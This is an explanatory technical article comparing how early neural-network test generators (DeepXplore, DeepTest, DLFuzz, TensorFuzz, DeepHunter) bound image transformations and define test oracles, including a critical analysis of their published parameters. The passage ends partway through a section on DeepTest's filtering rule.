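# How neural network test generators set bounds on image transformation parameters

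## Why must a test generator limit how far it changes an image?

An image model is a neural network that computes an answer from the pixels of a picture, such as the name of the object in it or the angle at which a car should steer. Developers train the model on labelled examples, then usually test it by counting its wrong answers on labelled pictures held back from training. But labelling takes human work, and a collection of ordinary photographs contains few rare conditions. A test generator makes more test pictures automatically by changing an existing picture (the seed image) into a new one (the mutant). It then runs the model on the mutant and reports a failure if the answer looks wrong.

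*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example. A steering network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left for a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. Nobody had to label the darker copy, because making a road scene a little darker does not move the road. If the picture is darkened all the way to black, however, no steering angle is right or wrong any more. Each tool therefore has to set a limit somewhere between these extremes. Any rule that sets such a limit is a bound, whether it is a range for the angle of rotation, a cap on how much a pixel may change, or a cap on how often the tool may apply a kind of change.

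Five tools from 2017 and 2018 handle the problem in different ways:

- DeepXplore (2017) changes pixels step by step until several models built for the same task disagree.
- DeepTest, which Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) presented at a conference in 2018, imitates changes in driving conditions, such as a tilted camera, fog or rain, to test steering networks.
- Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, borrow DeepXplore's step-by-step search but need only one model, and aim for changes too small to see.
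- The tool that Odena and Goodfellow describe in *TensorFuzz* (2018) adds random noise to an image and leaves the definition of a failure to the user.
- Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, chain several changes one after another, drawn from a menu of eight. A second version followed in 2019.

The models in these experiments all use designs from 2016 or earlier. They include LeNet digit readers with 52 to 268 neurons, VGG and ResNet photograph classifiers, DAVE-2 steering networks, and three entries from a steering challenge run by Udacity, an online school. The failure counts are useful for understanding how the tools' methods behave, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current vision model fails.

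### The common procedure

The procedure comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding a program randomly altered inputs and keeping the ones that reach new parts of the code. A run starts from seed images that reveal no error. Xie and colleagues sample only images that the model classifies correctly, and DeepXplore starts from images on which all its models agree. The tool then picks a change and a value for its transformation parameter, the number that sets how strong the change is (degrees of rotation, grey levels of added brightness). It runs the model on the altered image, called a mutant, and applies a test oracle, the rule that separates a wrong output from an acceptable one. The tool reports mutants that fail and may alter the others further, so small, harmless changes can add up to a large one.

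Most of the tools use some measure of coverage to choose which mutants to keep. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test image:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here *T* is the set of test images and *N* is the set of neurons. In the paper's toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

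The coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.75, all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% of the neurons in the smallest LeNet. Yet Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) object in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can reach 100%, and Odena and Goodfellow, citing the same group, say 25 random digits are enough for nearly full coverage. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the gap. TensorFuzz uses the distance between activation patterns instead of neuron coverage. It counts a mutant as new if its whole pattern is far enough from the nearest earlier one.

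Coverage does not indicate the correct answer for an image. A mutant that has become pure noise may well activate neurons that no ordinary digit activates, and a search guided by coverage alone would then keep that mutant and change it further.

### Two test oracles

A differential testing tool runs several models built for the same task and reports a failure when they disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to know the correct steering angle in advance. DeepXplore does this with three models per dataset, so it cannot catch an error that all three share. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That argument seems weak for handwritten digits, because their three networks were all LeNet variants trained on the same 60,000 images.

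The alternative is to compare the mutant's output with the seed image's output, or with the seed image's human label. DLFuzz and DeepHunter report a failure when the predicted class changes. The expected connection between the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. For classes it is simple equality. A steering angle can vary a little and still be safe, so Tian and colleagues tolerate some error. DeepTest accepts the model's angle for the mutant, θₜ, if

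$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where θ̂ is the human label for the seed image, MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ is a number that the tester sets.

Comparison with the seed image gives the wrong test result when the transformation changes the correct answer. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down can become a clear 9. The tool then reports a false failure if the model correctly answers "9", and lets the model pass if it still answers "6".

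Differential testing depends on the label less directly. Pei and colleagues argue that it frees DeepXplore from the restriction to invisible changes, since the models are compared with one another and no person has to inspect the mutant. This is only partly true, because a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, whatever the seed image showed, but not which one. DeepXplore's search pushes one model away from the seed image's class while holding the others to it, and Pei and colleagues propose a majority vote to label the mutants for retraining. One of DeepXplore's changes places small black patches on the image, which could erase the left side of a white 8 and leave a 3. The one model that disagrees with the rest may then be the only one with the right answer, and the majority vote would label the 3 as an 8.

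TensorFuzz shows that some failures can be detected without a label. Odena and Goodfellow searched for inputs that make a model's arithmetic return NaN ("not a number"), which is an error whatever the image shows. They also compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a 16-bit copy of itself, another case of differential testing. In that comparison they kept the mutants close to the seed images, because a disagreement over "garbage data with no true class" is less interesting.

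### Label preservation and validity

Label preservation means that the correct answer for the mutant is the same as for its seed image. The upside-down 6 fails only this requirement, because it now reads as a 9. It still has validity, meaning that it is a recognisable input of the kind the model is meant to handle.

If a generator blurs the 6 until it is unreadable, the image is no longer a valid test because it has no right answer to check. A mutant that has turned into a clear 9 is still usable once someone corrects its label, but the unreadable one should be discarded.

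Xie and colleagues do not distinguish between keeping an image recognizable and preserving its meaning. They say a mutant should have the same meaning as the seed image to a human viewer, but their examples of bad mutants are images that people cannot make out at all. A bound that excludes unrecognizable images may still allow a 6 to turn into a 9.

The correct output is less clear for steering. Tian and colleagues concede that after a 30-degree rotation, it is hard to define the correct steering angle without knowing what the image contains. The rotated image may still show a recognisable road, but whether the original angle still applies depends on that road.

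### Kinds of change and ways to measure them

Affine transformations, such as translation, scaling, shearing and rotation, move pixels but keep straight lines straight. Pixel-value transformations, such as changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise, alter the values of pixels but not the geometry of the scene.

A matrix of two rows and three columns describes an affine transformation. For a rotation by an angle *q*, Tian and colleagues give

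$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos q & -\sin q & 0 \\ \sin q & \cos q & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating an image by an angle *q* moves a pixel at (x, y), measured from the center of rotation, to (x cos *q* − y sin *q*, x sin *q* + y cos *q*). The last column of the transformation matrix holds any additional shift and is zero for a pure rotation. At 30 degrees, a pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (8.7, 5). At 180 degrees, it moves to (−10, 0), and the 6 is upside down. The obvious way to bound a rotation is to limit *q* to a range.

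For pixel-value transformations, a tool can instead measure how far the mutant is from the seed image. Three distances are common in this literature. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. Brightening three of them by 10, 20 and 20 levels gives an L0 distance of 3, an L2 distance of √(100 + 400 + 400) = 30 and an L∞ distance of 20. The table compares this change with two others that a person would also consider minor, assuming that no brightened pixel reaches the top of the scale.

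| Change to the digit | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three pixels brighter by 10, 20 and 20 levels | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Every pixel brighter by 10 levels | 784 | 280 | 10 |
| A white upright stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moved sideways by one pixel | 40 | about 1,613 | 255 |

Which change counts as larger depends on the distance used. Brightening the whole image is the smallest of the three changes by L∞ but the largest by L0. Moving the stroke by one pixel raises L∞ to its maximum, although the digit is plainly the same. Pixel distances are therefore a poor way to limit affine transformations, and a tool that allows both kinds of change needs a different limit for the affine ones. Sun and colleagues remark that there is no consensus on the best distance between activations inside a network and that the choice probably depends on the problem, which seems true of distances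 between images as well.

### Missed failures and false failures

Xie and colleagues describe the trade-off behind every bound. A conservative setting has tight bounds that allow only very small changes, so the mutant stays almost identical to its seed image. It is then meaningful but unlikely to expose a failure. Very large changes, which an aggressive setting with loose bounds allows, expose more failures, but those failures are also more likely to be meaningless.

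Xie and colleagues' results include an example of conservative bounds. On ResNet-20, a classifier for small colour photographs, the search guided by neuron coverage stopped finding anything new after 24 batches. From then on, each mutant was a single change away from an image already in the pool. This search found no failures, while searches guided by five other coverage measures each found between 6,100 and 7,900 on the same network. Xie and colleagues attribute the zero to the difficulty of causing an error with one conservatively bounded change. Some of the failures found by the other searches may be false, but the zero is still poor evidence that ResNet-20 is free of faults.

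The oracle's tolerance, λ, involves the same trade-off on the output side. Tian and colleagues expect that if DeepTest required an identical steering angle for every mutant, it would report many harmless deviations as failures. With a looser tolerance, it would miss real errors. The number of reported failures therefore depends on λ as well as on the strength of the rotation or blur. A tester can offset a loose bound on the image by allowing a larger deviation in the steering angle, but the test will then miss smaller errors.

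Errors caused by a bound that is too loose are easier to find afterwards than those caused by one that is too tight. A person can review the reported failures and discard the false ones, as Guo and colleagues did when they checked all 366 of DLFuzz's, but can't review failures that a tight bound kept the tool from generating.

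## How do DeepXplore, DLFuzz and TensorFuzz limit changes to pixels?

DeepXplore, DLFuzz and TensorFuzz all change pixel values without changing the geometry of the scene, so any of them could use a cap on L0, L2 or L∞ distance. Only TensorFuzz can enforce such a cap on every mutant, and its cap is optional. DLFuzz applies an L2 limit only to the mutants it keeps for further changes. DeepXplore restricts the kind of change but puts almost no limit on the amount.

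### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore picks one model at random and tries to move it away from the class *c* that all the models gave the seed image, while the others keep to it. Pei and colleagues express this aim as a number to maximise:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model *k* gives to class *c* for the image *x*, and *j* is the model that should disagree. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron *n* that no test image has activated yet, so the search also tries to raise neuron coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are unrelated to DeepTest's tolerance λ. For image models, DeepXplore sets λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1.

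The tool then repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the objective, which gives, for every pixel, how much the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
2. It alters the gradient so that only a permitted kind of change remains.
3. It multiplies the altered gradient by a step size, *s*, and adds the result to the image.
4. It runs all the models on the new image. If the chosen model now disagrees with the rest, the tool saves the mutant and moves on to another seed image. Otherwise it computes a new gradient from the image it has just altered.

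The bound sits in the second operation. An unrestricted gradient could change all 784 pixels of a digit independently, and a camera would hardly ever record the resulting pattern. Pei and colleagues want images that a camera could physically produce, so they permit three kinds of change:

- Lighting: every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient over the whole image decides the direction.
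- One rectangle: only the pixels inside a rectangle of *m* × *n* pixels may change, as if something covered part of the lens. The tool may place the rectangle anywhere. The gradient can brighten some pixels inside it and darken others, so the rectangle may fill with an arbitrary pattern.
- Small dark patches: at each step the tool selects a patch of *m* × *m* pixels and may only darken it, to imitate dirt on the lens. Later steps can select other positions.

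A separate rule keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. DeepXplore applies these rules at each step but never checks the total change from the seed image.

### How far DeepXplore can go

The lighting change matters most for the published results, because DeepXplore used it alone in all its image experiments except for a set of printed examples. The step size for images was 10. If each step adds 10 grey levels to every pixel, a pixel at 128 reaches 248 after 12 steps. The table shows three pixels of one image, assuming that a pixel's value stops changing when it reaches 255.

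| Steps of 10 | Pixel starting at 0 | Pixel starting at 128 | Pixel starting at 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 128 | 200 |
| 6 | 60 | 188 | 255 |
| 12 | 120 | 248 | 255 |
| 26 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

The pixels with values 128 and 200 start 72 levels apart. After 12 steps the gap has shrunk to 7, so an edge between them would be hard to see, and after 26 steps the whole image is white. A white image still satisfies every rule for a lighting change, since all its pixels lie between 0 and 255 and an overexposed camera could produce it.

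DeepXplore can't apply the pixel range as a limit on the whole image, because most MNIST digits contain both fully black and almost fully white pixels. If it rejected every lighting step that pushed a single pixel out of range, it could neither brighten nor darken such a digit, and it would find no test inputs on MNIST. It must therefore either clip each pixel to the range separately or let some values leave the range during the search.

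As long as the rectangle stays in one place, at most *m* × *n* pixels can differ from the seed image, which caps the L0 distance. But DeepXplore describes the rectangle only as "small" and gives no values for *m* and *n*. It calls the dark patches "tiny", again without a size, and sets no maximum number of patches. Sixteen 7 × 7 patches side by side would cover an entire MNIST image.

In practice the search often ends much earlier, because it stops at the first disagreement. A slight change is enough if the models under test disagree easily, but the search continues longer if they behave almost alike. DeepXplore measured this by comparing LeNet-1 with slightly different versions of itself, some of which had more or fewer filters per layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the image. The first disagreement took 18.7 iterations on average when the models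 differed by four filters per layer, 69.6 when they differed by one, and 616 when only 100 training images differed. Closely matched models are therefore probably tested on more distorted images, which makes it harder to compare their failures with those of other models.

DeepXplore's published algorithm has no cap on iterations. In the experiment with the LeNet-1 versions, Pei and colleagues gave up after 1,000 iterations, which is far too many to keep changes to the image small if each one adds 10 grey levels.

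### What a step of 10 means

The step size is hard to interpret because several published numbers don't fit a uniform change of 10 grey levels. For example, 26 steps of that size in one direction turn any image white or black, so the search couldn't usefully continue for 616 iterations. It could alternate between brightening and darkening, but it would mostly revisit the same images.

The running times also suggest that the step size *s* is not a number of grey levels. Pei and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.01 to 100 and recorded the time to the first disagreement. For the steering networks, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds. On MNIST, the smallest step was the fastest, at 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.62 seconds for a step of 10. If *s* were a number of grey levels, a step of 0.01 would need 100 iterations to brighten the image by a single level, and it should have been by far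 the slowest.

In Pei and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the average L1 distance between seed image and mutant ranged from 171 to 283. This distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so a single step that changes every pixel by 10 grey levels would already give 7,840. The reported figures make more sense if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they often do inside a neural network program. The average change per pixel is then 0.22 to 0.36, or 56 to 92 grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

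But a uniform step of 10 on a scale from 0 to 1 would turn the whole digit white at once. The tool therefore probably multiplies *s* by the average gradient, which can be much smaller than 1, so the real step varies between iterations. If so, the 10 does not limit the change in any fixed unit. Pei and colleagues chose it, along with the other settings, to find disagreements quickly and raise neuron coverage.

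The coverage term also pushes mutants further from their seed images. DeepXplore compared λ₂ = 0, which switches the term off, with λ₂ = 1 in three experiments on MNIST. The average L1 distance from the seeds rose from 237.9 to 283.3, from 194.6 to 253.2 and from 170.8 to 182.7. The paper presents this as a gain in diversity, but the distances seem to be weak evidence of that. The experiments allowed only lighting changes, so a larger average distance means little more than stronger brightening or darkening.

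*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later found that higher neuron coverage made inputs less natural and led to fewer detected defects. A tool that rewards coverage therefore has a greater need for a limit on total change, which DeepXplore lacks.

### DLFuzz's limit of 0.02

DLFuzz compares a mutant with its seed image, so Guo and colleagues need changes that preserve the label. Their objective is

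$$\text{obj} = \sum_{i} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i} n_i$$

where *c* is the model's confidence in its original answer, the c_i are its confidences in the next most likely classes (four by default), and the n_i are the outputs of the neurons that the tool wants to activate (ten by default). Raising this number pushes the image towards whichever wrong classes the model already finds most plausible.

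For each seed image, DLFuzz keeps a waiting list that at first contains only the seed image itself. It takes an image from the list, computes the gradient and applies the resulting change several times, three by default. After each change it makes two separate checks:

- If the mutant raises neuron coverage enough and its L2 distance from the original seed image is below 0.02, DLFuzz adds it to the waiting list.
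- If the model's answer has changed, DLFuzz reports the mutant as a failure and stops working on the image it took from the list.

DLFuzz applies its distance limit only when deciding whether to add a mutant to the waiting list. Suppose a mutant on the list is at a distance of 0.019 and the next change moves it to 0.03. DLFuzz drops the new mutant if the model's prediction stays the same, but reports it if the prediction changes, even though it is 50% over the limit.

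The limit still restricts reported mutants indirectly, because every one of them descends from an image that was either the seed image or within 0.02 of it. If a single change moves the image by at most *p*, and DLFuzz applies *n* changes to each image from the list, then every reported mutant satisfies

$$d(\text{mutant}, \text{seed image}) < 0.02 + n \cdot p$$

With *n* = 3 and *p* = 0.01, for example, the real cap would be 0.05. Guo and colleagues do not give *p*, so the real cap is unknown. The number of changes also varies between the example commands in their published instructions for the program, with three per image for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and five for MNIST. Neither command has an argument that sets the distance limit.

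New neurons get harder to activate as a run goes on, so DLFuzz gradually lowers the gain in coverage that it requires. Keeping the waiting list small then depends more on the distance limit. Guo and colleagues add that a user could raise this limit to retain more mutants at greater distances.

### The units of DLFuzz's distances

Guo and colleagues report the average L2 distance of the mutants that DLFuzz and DeepXplore found on the same six models.

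| Images | DeepXplore | DLFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, three LeNet models | 8.26 | 0.267 to 0.281 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-19 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

DLFuzz's changes are about 30 times smaller than DeepXplore's on MNIST and 5 to 8 times smaller on ImageNet. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. DLFuzz's average on MNIST is more than thirteen times its own limit of 0.02, and DeepXplore's mutants appear to be a hundred times further from the seed image on MNIST than on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues take their distance formula from an earlier paper and don't restate it, but arithmetic rules out some interpretations of the numbers.

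An absolute L2 distance is the length of the change. A relative distance divides this length by the L2 length of the seed image, so a value of 0.02 means that the change is 2% as long as the image. For example, a digit with 100 fully white pixels on a black background, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length of √100 = 10. The largest possible change to this image, inverting all 784 pixels, has a length of √784 = 28, which is a relative distance of 2.8. DeepXplore's average of 8.26 therefore can't be a relative distance.

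As an absolute distance on the same scale, 8.26 is quite plausible. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it is a change of 8.26 / √784 = 0.295 per pixel, or about 75 grey levels. The L1 distance is then 231, within the range of 171 to 283 that Pei and colleagues measured. Spread the same way, DLFuzz's 0.267 to 0.281 is about 2.5 grey levels per pixel.

The ImageNet figures are almost certainly not absolute distances. VGG-16 reads colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If those values are scaled from 0 to 1, brightening all of them by one grey level gives an absolute distance of about 1.5, nineteen times DeepXplore's average of 0.082. Yet Guo and colleagues say that DeepXplore's changes are visible. If the figures are relative and a typical pixel value is 120, then 0.082 corresponds to a change of about 10 grey levels, and DLFuzz's averages correspond to between 1 and 2.

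The most likely explanation is that the MNIST figures are absolute, while the ImageNet figures and the limit of 0.02 are relative. DLFuzz's MNIST mutants would then have an average relative distance of about 0.027 for the digit with 100 white pixels. This is slightly over the limit, which is consistent with the limit not applying to reported mutants. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, so it would be best to check the formula in the program before reusing the 0.02 in another tool.

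An L2 limit also doesn't determine how the change is spread across pixels. An absolute distance of 0.28 on MNIST could be a change of 2.5 grey levels on every pixel, which nobody would notice, or 72 levels on a single pixel, which would show up as a grey speck on the black background. DeepHunter's rule treats these two cases differently because it combines L0 and L∞.

### TensorFuzz's noise

TensorFuzz uses no gradient to change the image. It adds white noise, meaning an independent random amount at each pixel, and the user chooses the variance of that noise. Odena and Goodfellow offer this in two forms. In the plain form the noise has no limit on its total effect. In the constrained form the user also sets a cap, ε, on the L∞ distance, so that every pixel *i* of the mutant satisfies

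$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where x_i is the same pixel in the original image from which the mutant descends. In both forms TensorFuzz then clips the image, which means that it moves any value outside the range of the training images back to the nearest end of that range.

TensorFuzz keeps changing its own mutants, so it matters that the cap is measured from the original image. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. The standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half of the whole range, without clipping. A cap of 0.4 on each round would almost never take effect, and the image could still turn into static. The same cap measured from the original image limits the total change to each pixel, regardless of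 the number of rounds.

TensorFuzz is likely to build long chains of mutants, because it tends to choose recent images to change. The probability that it chooses image *k* next is proportional to e^(t_k − t), where t_k is the time at which the image joined the collection and *t* is the present. An image that joined one unit of time later is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Odena and Goodfellow found this faster than choosing uniformly, and their theory was that recent images are more likely to lead to new coverage.

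### When TensorFuzz needs a cap

Odena and Goodfellow used TensorFuzz for two tasks on MNIST that need different bounds. For one, a search for images that cause NaN errors, they deliberately built a classifier with an unsafe formula for its training loss. The classifier still reached 98% accuracy on validation images, and no MNIST image triggered the error. TensorFuzz found an image that did in each of ten runs, while a random search of 100,000 samples failed in all ten runs.

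A NaN is an error whatever the image shows, so the search for NaNs does not need to preserve the image's label. The image only has to be one the program could receive, with the right dimensions and pixel values in the right range, and clipping is enough to ensure that. A tighter bound would rule out images that reveal real faults without preventing any false failures.

The other task compared a 32-bit classifier with its 16-bit copy, which gave the same answers on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Here too, a mutation that changes the correct label causes no false failure, because both versions receive the same mutant. But the mutant should still look like some digit. On an image of pure static, the classifier may assign almost equal probabilities to two classes, so a tiny rounding difference can change its answer. Such a disagreement is weak evidence of how the 16-bit copy would perform in use.

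For this reason Odena and Goodfellow set the cap at 0.4, and they say that nearly all images this close to a seed image have an unambiguous class. They don't state the pixel scale. It almost certainly isn't 0 to 255, because a change of 0.4 would then be less than half a grey level. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, which seems large for a "small" region.

The claim is nevertheless reasonable for MNIST. A black pixel can rise to at most 0.4 and a white one can fall to no less than 0.6, so every pixel that began white remains brighter than every pixel that began black. Turning all values above 0.5 white and the rest black would therefore recover the original shape, except that some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes could end up on the wrong side of 0.5. A cap of 0.5 would not guarantee this, because black and white pixels could become the same grey.

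The argument has two limits. First, a mutant could contain a faint extra stroke at 0.4 next to original strokes at 0.6, and a person might then read a 3 as an 8. Independent noise would very rarely produce such a stroke, but a gradient search with the same cap might. Second, the argument depends on the strong contrast of MNIST. Neighbouring regions in a photograph often differ by much less than 102 grey levels, so a cap of 0.4 could erase most of the content.

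### What each tool measures from

| Tool | What it limits | Measured from | Does the limit apply to reported mutants? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | Kind of change and pixel range | The previous step | Yes, but it leaves the total change open |
| DLFuzz | L2 distance, below 0.02 | The original seed image | No, only to mutants kept for further changes |
| TensorFuzz, plain noise | Pixel range | Nothing | Yes |
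| TensorFuzz with a cap | L∞ distance, 0.4 in the 16-bit experiment | The original seed image | Yes |

A limit on each step controls the total change only if there is also a limit on the number of steps. DeepXplore could bound the total change by simply adding a maximum, such as 40 grey levels of brightening. The tester would then have to choose that maximum for each set of images.

Some later test generators have no seed image from which to measure pixel changes. *DiffGAN* (2024) presents a differential testing tool that uses a generative adversarial network, a model that has learned to produce new images resembling its training images. The tool varies the network's numeric inputs to look for images on which two classifiers disagree. The images stay valid mainly because the network can produce realistic ones, and a pixel distance would have no role in this.

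The ranking of the three older tools by strictness depends on the distance measure. On an MNIST digit with pixels from 0 to 1, TensorFuzz's cap of 0.4 per pixel permits an L2 distance of up to 0.4 × 28 = 11.2. That is about forty times DLFuzz's average L2 distance and more than the average of 8.26 for DeepXplore, which has no cap. DeepXplore's average lighting change, roughly 0.3 per pixel, would pass TensorFuzz's cap. DLFuzz makes by far the smallest changes, and is the only one of the three whose test oracle fails whenever the correct label changes.

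## How did DeepTest set its ranges for rotation, brightness and other changes?

DeepTest gives each transformation parameter a range and sets no limit on pixel distance. This suits the tool because four of its transformations are affine, and pixel distance measures affine changes poorly. Tian and colleagues chose ten settings for each of seven kinds of change and applied each of the 70 settings to 1,000 randomly picked road images, producing 70,000 mutated images.

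| Change | Parameter | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Shift along x and y, in pixels | (10, 10) to (100, 100) in steps of (10, 10) |
| Scale | Factor for width and height | 1.5 to 6 in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear | Horizontal shear factor | −1.0 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | Angle in degrees | 3 to 30 in steps of 3 |
| Contrast | Gain, which multiplies every pixel value | 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2 |
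| Brightness | Bias, which is added to every pixel value | 10 to 100 in steps of 10 |
| Blur | Size of the kernel, the block of pixels that the filter combines | Averaging 3×3, 4×4, 5×5, 6×6; Gaussian 3×3, 5×5, 7×7; median 3, 5; bilateral with diameter 9 |

The paper lists the 3×3 Gaussian kernel twice. The released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, has only three Gaussian kernels, so it has ten blur settings in total.

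### Ranges that run in one direction

Every range except blur's changes the image in only one direction. Shifts go right and down, rotations go counterclockwise, and shears all slant the image to the same side. Brightness and contrast only increase, and a contrast gain above 1 also brightens the image because it multiplies the pixel values directly. None of the seventy settings is designed to darken the image, so these tests could not have found the failure that Pei and colleagues reported for DeepXplore, where the car drove into the guardrail when the road was slightly darker.

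Tian and colleagues say that the changes imitate real conditions such as lens distortion and different camera angles, but they don't derive the ends of the ranges from measurements of those conditions. Judging by the code, they seem to have set each upper limit by choosing a step size and taking ten equal steps. The code numbers the settings from 1 to 10 and computes the parameter from that number *p*: the rotation is 3*p* degrees, the brightness bias is 10*p* and the scale factor is 1 + 0.5*p*. The largest rotation is therefore 30 degrees because each step is 3 degrees.

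### What the strongest settings do to a road image

The effect of a shift depends on the image size, which neither the paper nor the code specifies. The calculations below assume 640 × 480 pixels, the size that fits the code best. The script for Chauffeur, one of the three steering models, shrinks each image to 320 × 240, which has the same proportions. The script for another model, Epoch, removes the top 200 rows of each image, and that would leave only 40 rows if the images were 240 rows high.

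A shift of (100, 100) leaves 540 × 380 pixels of the original scene in the frame, or 67% of its area. The rest of the frame is black, and the lost part of the scene includes the bottom 100 rows, which show the road nearest to the car. The models lose a larger share of their usual input because they don't use the whole frame. Chauffeur uses only the lower half, and after the shift it receives 49% of the scene it normally would, while Epoch receives 54%. Both also receive part of the scene above the road that is normally outside their input.

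The shift may also change the correct steering angle. When the road appears further to the right, the image looks much like the view from a car too far to the left in its lane, and a driver there would steer back to the right. DeepTest still compares the model's answer with the original label.

A shear factor of −1.0 moves each row sideways by as many pixels as its distance from the top. The middle of the bottom row moves 479 pixels to the left, well outside the frame, so the image no longer shows the road directly in front of the car. A 30-degree rotation keeps the middle of the image but tilts a level horizon through the center, so that it runs from 185 pixels below the center at the left edge to 185 pixels above it at the right edge.

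A gain of 3.0 turns every pixel value above 85 into 255. In daylight, this probably turns the sky and much of a light-coloured road white, so lane markings there would disappear.

The blur settings are mild in comparison. Epoch's script shrinks the photograph from 640 columns to 128, so each column of the network's input already combines five columns of the photograph. Blurring the photograph before it is shrunk, by averaging over 6 × 6 pixels, removes little detail that the network would have received.

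### Scaling and brightness in the released code

The scale range looks like the most extreme. The paper describes scaling with a matrix, and if a tool applies this matrix in a frame of fixed size, a factor of 6 keeps one sixth of the width and height, or 1/36 of the scene's area (about 107 × 80 pixels). It would be hard to justify a steering angle from such a small part of a road.

ARiSE-Lab's scripts make a much weaker change. They enlarge the whole image to 3,840 × 2,880 pixels without cropping it. Chauffeur's script then shrinks it to 320 × 240, as it does with every image, so the network receives almost the same picture as it would without the enlargement. The script for Rambo, the third model, also shrinks the whole image to a fixed size.

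The sixfold enlargement affects Epoch because its script removes the top 200 rows after the image is enlarged. Those rows correspond to only 33 of the original 480, so Epoch receives the remaining 447 instead of the usual 280. Its input is still 128 rows tall, so the enlargement actually shrinks the road to 63% of its usual height.

The coverage results are consistent with this reading. With the same bound of 6, scaling increased the median number of activated neurons by 93% on Epoch, but by only 0.67% on Chauffeur's image network and between 0.41% and 4% on Rambo's three subnetworks.

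In some scripts, the values in the brightness range may also change an image's colour more than its brightness. For single changes, the Chauffeur and Epoch scripts use the addition function of OpenCV, an image-processing library. When given a colour image and a plain number, this function normally adds the number only to the first colour channel, which is blue here. A bias of 100 would then make the image much bluer but only slightly brighter. The scripts for guided search avoid this by adding the number to each channel separately.

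Chauffeur's failures fit this explanation. Its script stretches each image's brightness values over the full scale before passing it to the network, which should cancel most of a uniform brightening. Yet brightness caused 97 of its reported failures, more than any other single change. Running the function on one image would be an easy way to check this.

### How λ limits the steering error

DeepTest allows a squared steering error of up to λ · MSE_orig on transformed images, where MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images. A model that steers less accurately on the original images is therefore allowed larger errors on the transformed ones.

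If a model's MSE_orig is 0.01 and λ is 5, the squared error may be at most 0.05, so the predicted angle may differ from the label by up to √0.05 ≈ 0.22. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, which makes the largest allowed difference about 5.6 degrees.

Comparing the model's output with the human label can fail a mutant when the transformation had no effect and pass one when it changed the steering. Suppose the label is 0. If the model outputs 0.23 for both the seed image and the mutant, the mutant counts as a failure. If the model outputs 0.2 for the seed image and −0.2 for the mutant, the mutant passes, although the transformation moved the steering by 10 degrees. Tian and colleagues first considered comparing the model's two outputs with each other, which would avoid both problems but miss errors that the model makes on both images.

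The size of the tolerance used in the experiments is unclear. DeepTest reports mean squared errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. However, the released accuracy scripts for all three models print the square root of the mean squared error and label it "mse". If the published numbers came from these scripts, they are root mean squared errors, and Epoch's real mean squared error is 0.10² = 0.01.

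| Model | Published error | Tolerance at λ = 5 if this is the mean squared error | Tolerance at λ = 5 if this is its square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7 degrees | 3.4 degrees |
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5 degrees | 2.8 degrees |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7 degrees | 5.6 degrees |

The last column seems more likely to show the models' real accuracy, since the steering range is only 25 degrees to each side. The test oracle could still have used the larger numbers by mistake, and the released files don't include the code that applied the oracle.

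### How ε selects the settings

Tian and colleagues added a filter to reduce false failures, because some settings, such as the 30-degree rotation, make the correct steering angle unclear. The filter accepts a setting only if

$$|\text{MSE}_{(\text{trans},\,\text{param})} - \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}| \le \varepsilon$$

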